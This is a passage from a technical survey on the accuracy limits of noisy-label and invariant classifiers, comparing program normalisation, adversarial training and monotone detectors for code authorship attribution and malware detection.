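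The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were less clear-cut. One method tested, MixUp, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. When all the mislabeled images in a class had the same wrong label, MixUp's accuracy was 90.6% at 20% noise, 77.8% at 40% and 12.3% at 60%, which is consistent with the predicted tipping point of 50%. An ordinary network's accuracy was only 78.2% at 20% noise and 58.9% at 40%. The tipping point applies to a classifier that knows the noisy label distribution exactly, and a network trained on finite data can lose considerable accuracy at lower noise levels. At 20% noise, making the errors depend on the image lowered MixUp's accuracy by only another two points, far less than the synthetic data might suggest.

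Oyen and colleagues also give a quadratic formula for accuracy when both the training and test labels have uniform noise, which applies the linear rule twice. In the example, 10% noise lowers accuracy from 0.81 to 0.748, then to 0.698. The formula applies to a classifier whose predictions reproduce the training noise. A classifier that has learned the most likely labels makes the same predictions as it would without training noise, so only the noise in the test labels lowers its score.

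### Estimating the Bayes error from soft labels

All of these calculations need the label distribution, but most datasets record only one label per input. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.8 for "animal". Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use soft labels to estimate the Bayes error of a problem with two classes. If c_i is the probability of label 1 for input i, their estimate is the average probability of the less likely label:

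estimated Bayes error = (1/n) Σ_i min(c_i, 1 − c_i).

*Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2023) extends this to any number of classes by averaging 1 minus the largest probability. Neither version requires a trained classifier or the inputs, which is useful when privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its records. If the soft labels are exact, the two-class estimate is right on average, and by Ishida and colleagues' bound, an estimate from 10,000 soft labels is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

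An estimate that ignores the inputs cannot measure how much error invariance adds. The soft labels for a, b and c give an estimate of 0.19 whether or not a transformation connects a and b. Estimating the second part of the error would also require knowing the groups, averaging the soft labels within each group and applying the formula to these averages.

CIFAR-10H is the best-known source of soft labels for images. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people online to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. They collected 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 per image. For each image, the share of people who chose a class serves as that class's probability.

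These shares have sampling error, which biases the estimate downwards. With one vote per image, the less popular label always has a share of zero, so the estimated Bayes error is also zero. Zopf's ceilings for graphs were too high for the same reason when a group had only one member. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that the bias shrinks quickly as the number of votes grows, except for inputs near an even split. For CIFAR-10 with two classes and 50 votes per image, they bound the bias at 0.28 percentage points, whereas the earlier bound was 56 points. But the new bound is still more than five times the 0.05% error rate of a good classifier on this task, and it holds only if the votes follow the same distribution as the labels used to score that classifier.

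That assumption fails for CIFAR-10H. Ishida and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer, a neural network for images, had a lower test error than the estimated Bayes error on all four of their two-class versions of CIFAR-10. No classifier can have a lower error than the true Bayes error. They first suspected that the network had benefited from overlap between its training and test images, but its error remained below the estimate on a newly collected test set.

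A difference in labelling explains the result better. CIFAR-10 was built by searching the internet for images of each class, shrinking them to 32 × 32 pixels and having people remove mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H participants saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, so they were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network on labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

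The discrepancy can be large. Jeong and colleagues estimate a Bayes error of 4.56% for CIFAR-10H with all ten classes, although a classifier had reached an error of 0.5% on the original labels. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the corresponding figures are 28% and 3%. A Bayes error estimated from votes therefore limits how accurately a classifier can predict the votes of similar people under similar conditions, but it need not limit accuracy on labels assigned with better information.

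The vote shares also cannot distinguish label noise from real ambiguity, since people may choose a less popular label out of carelessness or because it also fits the image.

### Correcting and checking the estimates

Ushio and colleagues correct distorted soft labels using one original label per input. Their method, isotonic calibration, ranks the inputs by soft label and then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the original labels in that order. With enough data, it gives the right Bayes error if the soft labels rank the inputs correctly, even if every individual value is wrong. On CIFAR-10 it removed most of the overestimate. The ranking assumption is still substantial, because shrinking images may hide the decisive detail in one and leave another as clear as before.

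Calibration in the usual sense is too weak a requirement for estimating the Bayes error from soft labels. A set of soft labels is calibrated if, among the inputs with a soft label of 0.7, 70% have label 1, and likewise for every other value. Ushio and colleagues consider two equally common classes that a classifier could separate perfectly. If every input has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is 50% when the true value is zero. This follows from the formula for groups, because equal soft labels pool inputs that a classifier could tell apart, and the estimate then includes the error from giving them all the same answer.

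The same danger affects methods that pool neighbouring inputs. When each input has only one recorded label, Jeong and colleagues estimate its soft label by averaging the labels of all inputs within a chosen distance. In a simulation with four classes, the Bayes error estimated from these soft labels converged to the true value after about 10,000 examples. But if the distance is too large, the averages mix inputs whose most likely labels differ, and the estimated error is too high.

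Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, which makes these methods hard to check. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) describes a test that adds uniform label noise at several known rates and checks whether the estimates rise as the noise formula predicts. Ushio and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on six datasets, and isotonic calibration was among the best three on five of the datasets. Passing the test does not by itself show that a method correctly estimates the Bayes error before noise was added, because estimates can follow the formula from any starting value. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) advises testing estimators on several distributions, because their performance may vary from one to another.

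With few annotators, the choice of estimator can change the conclusion about how much error is irreducible. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labelled with emotions. The most accurate model had an error of 38%. Irreducible disagreement accounted for 39% of that error under one estimator and all of it under another. The paper concludes that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions is irreducible. It recommends that benchmarks report a range, and that designers choose the number of annotators based on how narrow they want that range to be.

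### When one label dominates

Accuracy can also understate how much enforcing invariance degrades a classifier. When a and b must share a label, the most accurate invariant classifier in the example predicts 1 for all three inputs. Its accuracy is 0.63, the overall frequency of label 1. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates on the two labels, is 0.5 for any constant classifier.

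Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the soft-label method to this measure. If θ is the overall probability of label 1 and η(x) its probability at x, the lowest possible balanced error is

½ Σ_x μ(x) · min(η(x)/θ, (1 − η(x))/(1 − θ)).

This formula gives 0.21 for the separate inputs a, b and c, and 0.49, hardly better than guessing, for the group {a, b} and c. Invariance therefore raises this value by 0.28, while it lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.18.

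Ushio and colleagues also point out that label noise leaves the best classifier under this measure unchanged. In the earlier example, training noise turns a quarter of the 1s into 0s. The group {a, b} then has more 0s than 1s, but it still contains 81% of all the 1s and only 79% of all the 0s, so the best label for balanced error remains 1. This result requires the flip rate to depend only on the label, and it can fail if some inputs are mislabeled more often than others with the same true label.

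## One-way transformations, and what adversarial training could reach in principle

The best invariant accuracy is a limit for classifiers that must be invariant at every input. Adversarial training asks for less, because it rewards a stable answer only where that answer is also correct. Suppose that it worked perfectly, with a search that always found the worst changed version of an example, the full distribution in place of a sample, a model that could represent any function, and a loss that counted errors. It would then reach the best robust accuracy,

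best robust accuracy = max_f Σ_x μ(x) · η_{f(x)}(x) · [f is constant on T(x)],

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

An invariant classifier is constant on every T(x), so its robust accuracy equals its natural accuracy. It is one of the candidates in this maximum, and no classifier has a robust accuracy above its natural accuracy. Therefore

best invariant accuracy ≤ best robust accuracy ≤ 1 − Bayes error.

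A gap on the left means that enforcing invariance everywhere lowers even the accuracy under attack. Whether this gap exists depends on the direction of the edges in the relational graph.

### Three patterns

Wang and colleagues distinguish three patterns of arrows. In the table, every input's label is certain, and the probabilities for the first two patterns are illustrative.

| Pattern | Probabilities | Best natural accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Best invariant accuracy |
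|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → z, same label | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x ⇄ z, different labels | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| z₁ ← x → z₂, different labels for z₁ and z₂ | 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.51 or 0.49 |

When x and z have the same label, an invariant classifier gives both the right answer, and robustness is free.

When x and z have different labels and each can be transformed into the other, a classifier that labels both correctly has a natural accuracy of 1 but a robust accuracy of 0, because an attacker can always switch to the other input. Giving both inputs the label of x raises robust accuracy to 0.6 and lowers natural accuracy to the same value. Achieving the best robust accuracy therefore requires giving up some natural accuracy. Malware that can use either of two programming interfaces is an example of this case.

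A single one-way arrow from x to z, where the two inputs have different labels, is a case between these patterns. A classifier can be robustly right about x only if it gives z the label of x, so the best robust accuracy is again the larger of the two probabilities, and invariance does not lower it. Invariance can still lower natural accuracy. If z is the more probable input, a classifier that labels both inputs correctly has the best robust accuracy and a natural accuracy of 1. An attacker can make it misclassify x, but this is true of any classifier with the best robust accuracy. An invariant classifier with the same robust accuracy misclassifies x even without an attack.

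### One input that can become either of two others

In the third pattern, invariance lowers robust accuracy as well. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers in the table. A classifier that labels both z₁ and z₂ correctly cannot be robustly correct on x, because x can be transformed into either of them and their labels differ. This lowers its robust accuracy by only 0.02, to 0.98, because z₁ and z₂ cannot be transformed into anything else. It can still label x itself correctly, for a natural accuracy of 1.

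An invariant classifier must give all three inputs the same label. Wang and colleagues state that its accuracy is at most 0.49, which is correct only if x has a third label. If x has the same label as z₁, predicting that label for all three inputs gives an accuracy of 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51. In a problem with two labels, such as malware and harmless, x must share a label with one of its two neighbours, so the maximum accuracy is 0.51.

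The shared label can also be the better choice. Suppose that x has the label of z₁. Labelling z₁ and z₂ separately gives a robust accuracy of μ(z₁) + μ(z₂), while one shared label gives μ(z₁) + μ(x), so the shared label is better when x is more probable than z₂. If x has a third label, sharing that label is better when x is more probable than z₁ and z₂ together.

Wang and colleagues mention code injection as a practical case, where x is an abstract function and z₁ and z₂ implement it for different purposes. There is little reason to want a classifier to give both the same label.

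### Why the two optima coincide for reversible transformations

If every transformation is reversible, the gap disappears. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take an equivalence group C and any two inputs in it. Each can become the other, and neither can become anything outside C. Hence T(x) = C for every x in C.
2. Suppose that a classifier f uses two or more labels within C. Then T(x) contains inputs with different answers for every x in C, so f is robust nowhere in C, and C adds nothing to its robust accuracy.
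3. Giving all of C one label instead can only raise robust accuracy, and it affects no other group. Some classifier with the best robust accuracy therefore gives every group a single label. Such a classifier is invariant, so the best robust accuracy cannot exceed the best invariant accuracy.

Ideal adversarial training and exact normalisation thus have the same limit when transformations are reversible, even though only normalisation is designed to be invariant. The argument holds for both probabilistic and deterministic labels.

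It also works under the weaker condition that any two inputs x and x′ in a component can reach some common input w. This extension follows from the definitions and is not a result of Wang and colleagues. If f is robust at both x and x′, then f(x) = f(w) = f(x′). All the inputs in the component at which f is robust therefore share a label, so the component adds at most the total of its most likely label, which an invariant classifier can also achieve. In the third pattern, z₁ and z₂ cannot reach a common input.

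The weaker condition matters for real lists of rewrites. Wang and colleagues describe meaning-preserving changes to programs as reversible by default. Having the same behaviour is a symmetric relation, but their list includes deleting functions that the program never calls and has no rewrite that restores them. If two programs are identical except that each has an uncalled function the other lacks, deleting those functions turns both into the same program. Merging the two does not reduce robust accuracy, even though neither can be rewritten as the other.

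### Equivalence groups instead of components

The 2020 version of the method normalises by component, so it replaces x, z₁ and z₂ in the third pattern with a single representative, and the classifier cannot tell z₁ from z₂. The 2022 version normalises by equivalence group. No transformation leads back from z₁ or z₂ to x, so each of the three inputs is its own group and normalisation leaves it unchanged. A robust accuracy of 0.98 therefore remains attainable.

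Wang and colleagues prove that normalising by equivalence group never lowers the best robust accuracy, whatever one-way steps the attacker also has. Suppose a classifier f has the best robust accuracy, and we relabel each equivalence group in which f uses several labels, giving the whole group one of them. If f was robust at an input x, it was constant on T(x). If T(x) contains one member of a group, it contains them all, because an attacker who has reached one can go on to the others. So f already gave each group in T(x) a single label, and the relabelling changes nothing there. The new classifier is therefore robustly right wherever f was, and it can run on normalised inputs because it gives each equivalence group one label.

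However, normalising by equivalence group protects only against changes within a group, so an attacker can still turn x into z₁. Normalising by component would prevent this, because it protects against every transformation on the list.

### Normalising what is reversible and training on the rest

Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two methods, normalising the reversible transformations and then training adversarially on the normalised inputs against the one-way transformations. By the theorem, normalising does not lower the best achievable robust accuracy. It also shrinks the search, because the exponentially many variants that an attacker can produce by substitution become a single input. Once each equivalence group is a single node, the remaining graph has no cycles, so the search during training never returns to a node it has left.

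Their malware detector combines normalisation with adversarial training. Its input records which of 22,761 library functions a Windows program uses. The normaliser merges each of nearly 2,000 groups of interchangeable functions into a single feature, and adversarial training deals with attackers who add superfluous calls. Resistance to substitutions is guaranteed to the extent that the groups are correct, but resistance to additions depends on how good the search for adversarial examples was during training.

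The published training objective gives f the changed version of a normalised input directly, whereas at test time f receives the normalised version of whatever the attacker submits. These two inputs can differ if the added code itself has equivalent versions, in which case the search should normalise again after each step.

### Attackers who can only add

Additions are one-way, but they do not produce the third pattern. Programs with feature sets S and S′ can both become a program with all the features in either set, so any two inputs have a common destination. If additions are unlimited, the whole input space is one component that meets the weaker condition above. The best robust accuracy is then the frequency of the more common label, so even ideal adversarial training could not beat a classifier that always predicts that label. On Wang and colleagues' data, with 19,000 harmless and 19,000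 malicious programs, that accuracy is 50%.

This discouraging result comes from treating both labels alike. A harmless program counts as a failure if somebody could add enough suspicious features to make the detector flag it, but developers of harmless software have no reason to add them. The attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiment also alter only the malware.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines robustness for this one-sided case. Transformations must never change the decision from "malicious" to "benign", but may change it from "benign" to "malicious". Such a detector must be monotone along the arrows, meaning that if it flags a program, it also flags everything the program can become. An arrow therefore forces an error only if it runs from a malicious input to a harmless one. If it runs from a harmless x to a malicious z, the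 detector can clear x and flag z.

If malware counts as detected only when the detector flags every version of it, and harmless programs are judged unmodified, then for any detector there is a monotone one that does at least as well. Any detector can be made monotone by also clearing every program that could be transformed into one it already clears. The malware this newly misses could already evade the original detector, and no harmless program is newly flagged. Gimenez and colleagues prove a related result, that every robust detector is a monotone function of suitably processed features.

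This depends on the choice of features. The number of imported functions can only grow under additions, but the proportion of a particular byte in the file falls when an attacker adds other bytes. An attacker can also replace a call to CreateFile with one to CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises another, so neither count is safe, but their sum does not change. Adding the two counts is a form of normalisation, and a monotone classifier applied to the sum then replaces adversarial training in the combined method. Gimenez and colleagues also propose a system that learns such sums from examples of attacks, but its guarantee covers only the changes included in its training.

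Monotonicity can also reduce accuracy, because a feature that attackers can add must never count as evidence that a program is harmless. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. Their own detector for Android apps, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across all the app's features. Its score cannot fall when these values rise, so adding a feature never lowers it. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded MalSets over a 30-month test period. Its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, was the highest under attack and among the best without attacks.

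MalSets obeys the same constraint, so the earlier loss probably came more from the algorithm than from the data distribution. Part of MalSets' advantage may come from richer inputs, because it can use features absent from the training data, whereas older detectors ignore them. Herzog and colleagues leave deletion and obfuscation out of their threat model, so the guarantee does not cover attackers who can do either.

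### The difficulty of finding the worst changed input

Ideal adversarial training assumes that the search for the worst changed input succeeds. But Wang and colleagues prove that this search is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size and unlimited time. Most computer scientists doubt that PSPACE-hard problems have efficient algorithms.

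The difficulty is the size of the graph. With d yes-or-no features there are 2^d possible inputs, though a short list of rules may describe all the arrows between them. If f is wrong on exactly the inputs that have a certain property, finding the worst version of x requires deciding whether x can reach any of those inputs.

Wang and colleagues trace the hardness of this question to a problem about finite automata, machines that read a string letter by letter and move between a fixed number of states. The problem is to decide whether there is a string that every machine in a given list accepts. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that this is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. In the corresponding attack, the input records the current state of every machine, and each letter becomes a transformation that moves all the machines at once. The classifier is wrong only when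 every machine is in an accepting state. Twenty machines with ten states each need an input of only 20 entries, but there are 10²⁰ such inputs, and the shortest successful chain of transformations may be extremely long.

Exact normalisation does not avoid this difficulty in general. Every move in a sliding-block puzzle can be undone, but deciding whether one position can be turned into another is also PSPACE-complete. With an exact normaliser, we could decide this by checking whether the two positions have the same normal form.

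In the other direction, Wang and colleagues argue that for reversible transformations, normalising is never harder than finding the worst transformed input, because that input can serve as the group's representative. Their argument needs a small repair, because the worst input depends on the correct label, which can differ between members of a group and is unknown at test time. Using one fixed label for every search fixes this.

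Normalisation lets designers choose rewrites that are easy to handle. The heuristic normaliser applies only rewrites that lower a program's score by at least one. If the score is the number of for-loops plus the number of C-style input and output statements, a program with seven for-loops and five such statements needs at most 12 rewrites. The normaliser also runs once per program, whereas adversarial training has to search again as the model changes.

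### When the model is limited

The two optima may differ if the classifier cannot represent every function. In the earlier example with five yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₁′ are interchangeable, and a linear classifier can label every input correctly only after normalisation has merged them. Without normalisation, it must mislabel at least one of the 32 possible inputs, and its robust accuracy depends on which inputs it mislabels.

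Suppose that all 32 inputs are equally likely. Reusing the weights from the normalised classifier, with 0.4 for both x₁ and x₁′, gives a single error, on {x₁, x₁′, x₃}. But {x₁, x₃} and {x₁′, x₃} can both be transformed into that input, so the classifier is robustly correct on only 29 of the 32. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.9 for x₁, x₁′, x₂, x₃ and x₄, and a threshold of 2, the single error moves to {x₂, x₄}, which is an equivalence group by itself, so robust accuracy is 31/32. Ideal adversarial training would favour the second set of weights, but no linear classifier on the original features can do better than 31/32, while a linear classifier on the normalised features reaches 32/32.

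## Normalisation and adversarial training compared on program code

Exact normalisation and ideal adversarial training have the same best robust accuracy when transformations are reversible, but neither is practical for real programs. Wang and colleagues therefore compared workable versions of the two methods on identifying a C++ program's author and detecting Windows malware.

### A normaliser that lowers a score

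The heuristic normaliser of Wang and colleagues gives each program x a score, λ(x), equal to the total count of 16 syntactic features, including for-loops, C-style input and output statements, character arrays and unused functions. It applies only rewrites that lower this score and stops when none is left. For example, it turns for-loops into while-loops but never the reverse.

The number of rewrites is therefore at most λ(x), provided that each rewrite lowers the total and not just the count it targets. In one published example, turning a for-loop into a while-loop adds a pair of braces, and blocks in braces are also a listed feature. The total falls only if that feature counts just the braces that the normaliser can remove.

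The descent can stop at different forms for equivalent programs, so the classifier is only approximately invariant. For example, the list of rewrites seems to allow two results for a program that declares a loop variable on one line and uses it in a for-loop on the next. If the normaliser moves the declaration into the loop header and then converts the for-loop to a while-loop, the variable is declared and set in a single statement before the loop. If an attacker has already converted the loop, there is no for-loop header to move the declaration into, so the declaration and assignment stay separate.

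The normaliser covers 35 of the 42 rewrites in the attack by Quiring and colleagues. Apart from renaming, the main omission is inlining, which replaces a function call with the function's body. Wang and colleagues left inlining out because it can break other files that use the function. Their table lists several rewrites in one direction only, such as replacing single-precision numbers with double-precision ones, although they state that every normalising rewrite has a reverse counterpart in the attack. Replacing single precision with double can change how a program rounds results, so it doesn't always preserve behaviour.

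### Naming the author among 204 programmers

The authorship experiment used the 1,632 Code Jam files, in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight problems. Wang and colleagues split the files eight ways, each time testing on the solutions to one problem and training on the other seven. They used two existing models: a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network that processes its input as a sequence. They applied adversarial training only to the LSTM because it needs a model that learns in small steps.

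The attacker used the model's scores to search for a sequence of rewrites that would change the predicted author. The weakest attack ignored the normaliser. The adaptive attack scored each candidate after normalisation, and the strongest attack also used the seven uncovered rewrites. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Unaltered files | Attack ignoring the normaliser | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, all 42 rewrites |
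|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised LSTM | 78.7 | 73.7 | 71.2 | 49.9 |
| Normalised random forest | 76.1 | 72.3 | 70.5 | 37.3 |
| Adversarially trained LSTM | 76.7 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Undefended LSTM | 88.4 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| Undefended random forest | 90.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 1.0 |

If the normaliser were exact, an attack limited to the 35 rewrites it covers would have no effect. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for the LSTM and 5.6 for the random forest, so the normaliser is fairly close to exact on these files. A better search might find more cases where it fails.

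Normalisation raises overall accuracy only if attacks are common enough. By these figures, the normalised LSTM is more accurate than the undefended one when more than about 16% of files come from an adaptive attacker limited to the rewrites that normalisation covers. For the random forest, the threshold is about 20%.

The last column is harder to interpret. In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang and colleagues report the same 49.9% and 37.3% for an attack that uses only the seven uncovered rewrites. Against that attack, the undefended models score 21.1% and 10.2%. If the table above reuses those results for the normalised models, its last column compares different attacks and overstates the benefit of normalisation against uncovered rewrites, though the benefit would still be 27 to 29 percentage points.

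### A weakened search and an ambiguous loss of accuracy

The adversarially trained LSTM's results are weak evidence of what adversarial training could achieve with more computation. The full attack search takes minutes per file, and a standard training run would repeat it at every step. To finish within a month on a 72-core server, Wang and colleagues started from the undefended LSTM and generated the attacked files only once per pass through the data. The network had therefore changed by the time it was trained on many of them. They also cut the maximum search depth from 25 to 5 and the number of random trials at each point from 50 to 10.

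The resulting network scored about 60% against the weakened attack but 30.8% against the full one. Training with the full search would probably have narrowed that gap, but it's unclear from this experiment whether it would have matched the normalised LSTM's 71.2%. Even training with the weakened attack took more than 20 days, while the undefended models trained in less than 12 hours and normalising the files took less than 12 hours more. This is strong evidence that normalisation is the better use of limited computation, but there is little evidence here about the best accuracy either method can reach.

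Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on unaltered files to the inevitable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. With normalisation, the random forest lost 14.3 points and the LSTM lost 9.7. The loss that invariance itself requires depends only on the data distribution and the rewrites, so it must be the same for both models and cannot explain this difference. Chance variation between the splits may explain some of it, and the rest must come from how well each model learns with and without normalisation. The adversarially trained LSTM lost 11.7 points although its predictions were far from invariant, so a loss of this size need not result from invariance.

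Limited data is a likely cause. Each programmer contributes only seven training files, and the test problem is always new. A preference for for-loops or printf is easy to learn from seven files, but normalisation removes such clues. A classifier that knows the distribution may identify the author just as well from the clues that remain, but learning to use them may take many more examples. The imperfect normaliser makes this worse when it leaves equivalent files in different forms.

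Counting labels within groups, as Zopf did for graphs, would not show how much of the loss is unavoidable. The programs are dozens of lines long and keep their original variable names, so two programmers' normalised files would seldom be identical. Almost every group in the sample would therefore contain only one file, and the estimated ceiling would be close to 100% regardless of the true limit.

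### Detecting malware

The malware experiment used Sleipnir, a dataset of the library functions that Windows programs use. Wang and colleagues compared their combination of normalisation and adversarial training with three other ways of training the same small neural network. The attacker could add library calls or replace existing ones with equivalents, and an attack counted as successful if any of several search methods found a version that evaded the detector. Only the malware was altered, so attacks did not affect the false alarm rate. All figures are percentages.

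| Detector | Missed malware, unaltered | Missed malware, attacked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation and adversarial training | 5.0 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial training alone | 5.8 | 27.9 | 12.1 |
| Earlier adversarial training, additions only | 6.4 | 89.9 | 10.7 |
| Undefended | 6.2 | 100 | 10.0 |

Natural accuracy fell much less here than for authorship. The test set contained equal numbers of harmless and malicious programs, so accuracy on unaltered programs was about 91.6% for the combined method and 91.9% for the undefended network. The combined method raised more false alarms but missed less unaltered malware, which suggests that part of the difference is a shift in the threshold for flagging a program. A fairer comparison would set all four detectors to the same false alarm rate.

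A small loss of accuracy is plausible in malware detection. A program's choice between two equivalent functions may be slight evidence that it is malicious, but what it does with its functions is much stronger evidence. In authorship attribution, the choice between equivalent forms is a large part of the evidence.

The search used in adversarial training was again incomplete. Most of the successful attacks on the network that used only adversarial training came from a method that looks for the most damaging combination within each group of equivalent functions. This method was too slow to include in training. The combined detector does not need to train against it, because normalisation makes every combination within a group look the same. The earlier detector, trained only against one method of adding calls, missed 89.9% of the malware once the attacker could also substitute functions and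 use other searches.

Wang and colleagues formed the 2,000 or so groups of equivalent functions from patterns in function names, such as functions with the same name in different libraries. About 500 groups have more than two members, and the largest has 23. Functions with similar names may not be interchangeable without further changes to the program. Grouping functions that aren't equivalent discards information without improving security, and an attacker can still use an equivalent function with an unrelated name.

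### What monotone detectors give up

A monotone detector resists additions without any search during training. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built one from decision trees in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, using 1.1 million programs with scan records from 2011 to 2014. It is the earlier detector whose 13-point loss Herzog and colleagues cite.

They first asked which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. For example, a malware author can easily make a program open more files, but removing a file access may break it. They dropped features that an attacker can easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses that a program contacts. They kept the feature for trusted digital signatures but inverted it, so that it is 1 when the signature is missing, because an attacker can remove a signature but can't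 easily obtain one.

Some of these changes are forms of normalisation, though not described as such. Programs can load a library in two ways, and attackers can easily switch between them, so Incer and colleagues merged the features for the two into one. They also replaced the separate features for different packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents, with one feature for the use of any packer. Wang and colleagues object that monotone detectors guard only against additions. This is true of monotonicity alone, but merging features also guards against some substitutions.

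Averaged over five test periods, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference the "cost of security". But the monotone detector also had fewer features, about 100,000 compared with about 200,000, so the difference combines the effects of monotonicity and of discarding features. Training an ordinary detector on the smaller feature set would have separated the loss due to discarding features from the loss due to the monotonicity constraint or the way the software enforces it.

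These losses can't be compared directly with those on Sleipnir, because Incer and colleagues allowed about one false alarm per hundred harmless programs, while the Sleipnir detectors raised ten to twelve. Incer and colleagues also trained on past programs and tested on later ones, which is closer to how a detector works in practice.

The accuracy lost to invariance would shrink over time if attackers gradually abandoned the clues that only an ordinary detector uses. The same experiment gives some evidence on this. The two detectors trained on data up to March 2013 were 11 points apart at first, but 2 points apart on programs from June 2014. For detectors trained up to July 2013, the gap fell from 8 points to 3. However, detectors trained up to November 2013 or February 2014 were still 11 to 12 points apart in June 2014. False alarm rates also drifted, so the results don't show a clear trend.

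A hybrid that flags a program if either the monotone detector or an ordinary one flags it recovers most of the loss. One such hybrid caught 73% of unaltered malware at about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56%, and the permitted changes can't hide those programs from it. The other 17% were caught only by the ordinary detector and could be altered to evade it. Because the hybrid is not invariant, it can use clues that work only against malware authors who don't try to hide. Its guaranteed detection rate of 56% is lower than the 61.9% of the monotone detector alone, because the two detectors must share the allowance for false alarms.

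### Language models and the authorship of code

Language models still struggle to identify authorship when code has been disguised. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, on the same Code Jam collection. They gave the models two programs and asked whether the same person had written both. In half of the 200 pairs, the second program was by the same author but disguised. In the other half, it was by someone else and imitated the first author's style. For rewrites made with the method of Quiring and colleagues, accuracy was between 53.5% and 65.5%. Warning the models about possible disguises raised the best result to 70%.

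Choi and colleagues conclude that language models seem more resistant than older methods, on which the attacks succeeded more than 77% of the time. The comparison is misleading because guessing is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question but only about 0.5% of the time among 204 authors. An accuracy of 65.5% on the yes-or-no question is closer to guessing than to reliable attribution.

Training on rewritten code has a clearer benefit. Dipongkor and colleagues tested two language models that had been trained to represent a program and its rewritten versions similarly. The rewrites renamed variables, reordered statements and added dead code. Attacks that used similar rewrites succeeded much less often on these models than on the models they were built from. This invariance is learned and is not guaranteed to extend to kinds of rewrites that were not used in training.

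Their results also show how hard it is to tell ambiguous labels from other causes of error. On solutions from the programming site LeetCode, accuracy was 64% for C++ and 94% for C#, although C++ had far more examples. Dipongkor and colleagues explain this by the similar style of the C++ solutions. But the C++ files came from 142 authors and the C# files from four, so a classifier that recognises C# has only four candidates left.

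Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, applied a more aggressive normaliser to code written by language models. They collected solutions to 257 short Python problems from twelve models. The normaliser removes comments, documentation and type annotations, gives local variables neutral names and prints the code in a standard layout. After normalisation, the programs of the five main models passed exactly the same tests as before.

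Because it also removes names, this normaliser makes many programs identical. Among pairs of solutions to the same problem, 7% to 11% became identical when one was by GPT-5, and 26% to 33% did for three other pairs of models. Before normalisation, the share was at most 2%. This allows a direct calculation of part of the unavoidable loss. Suppose a classifier must decide which of two models wrote which solution. For identical solutions it is right half the time, so if a share s of the pairs is identical, its accuracy over all pairs can't exceed

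1 − s/2.

For the three pairs of models with the most overlap, the ceiling is about 84% to 87%. The true ceiling may be lower, because solutions that differ can still be ambiguous.

On the pairs that still differed, a simple classifier trained on short character sequences was right 93% to 96% of the time when one solution was by GPT-5, and 58% to 83% of the time for the other pairs. On the original code, it was right 74% to 100% of the time. Prompted language models did far worse. GPT-5 picked out its own solution from a pair with one by Grok 4 Fast 81.9% of the time before normalisation and 45.2% afterwards. The trained classifier still reached 93.9% on the normalised pairs. Barkhordar and Thapa conclude that GPT-5 had relied on documentation. Normalisation removed the clue that GPT-5 used but left many others, so nearly all of its loss was avoidable in principle. The same could be true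 of much of the loss in the Code Jam experiment.

### When the label depends on behaviour

If the label depends on what a program does, rewrites that preserve behaviour connect only inputs with the same label, so the theory predicts no unavoidable loss of accuracy. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) tests this prediction by giving models already trained on code extra training on rewritten programs. The models became more robust at classifying programs and detecting code clones, and their performance on unaltered code stayed the same or improved. Any improvement on unaltered code must come from better learning, because invariance can't raise the best possible accuracy.

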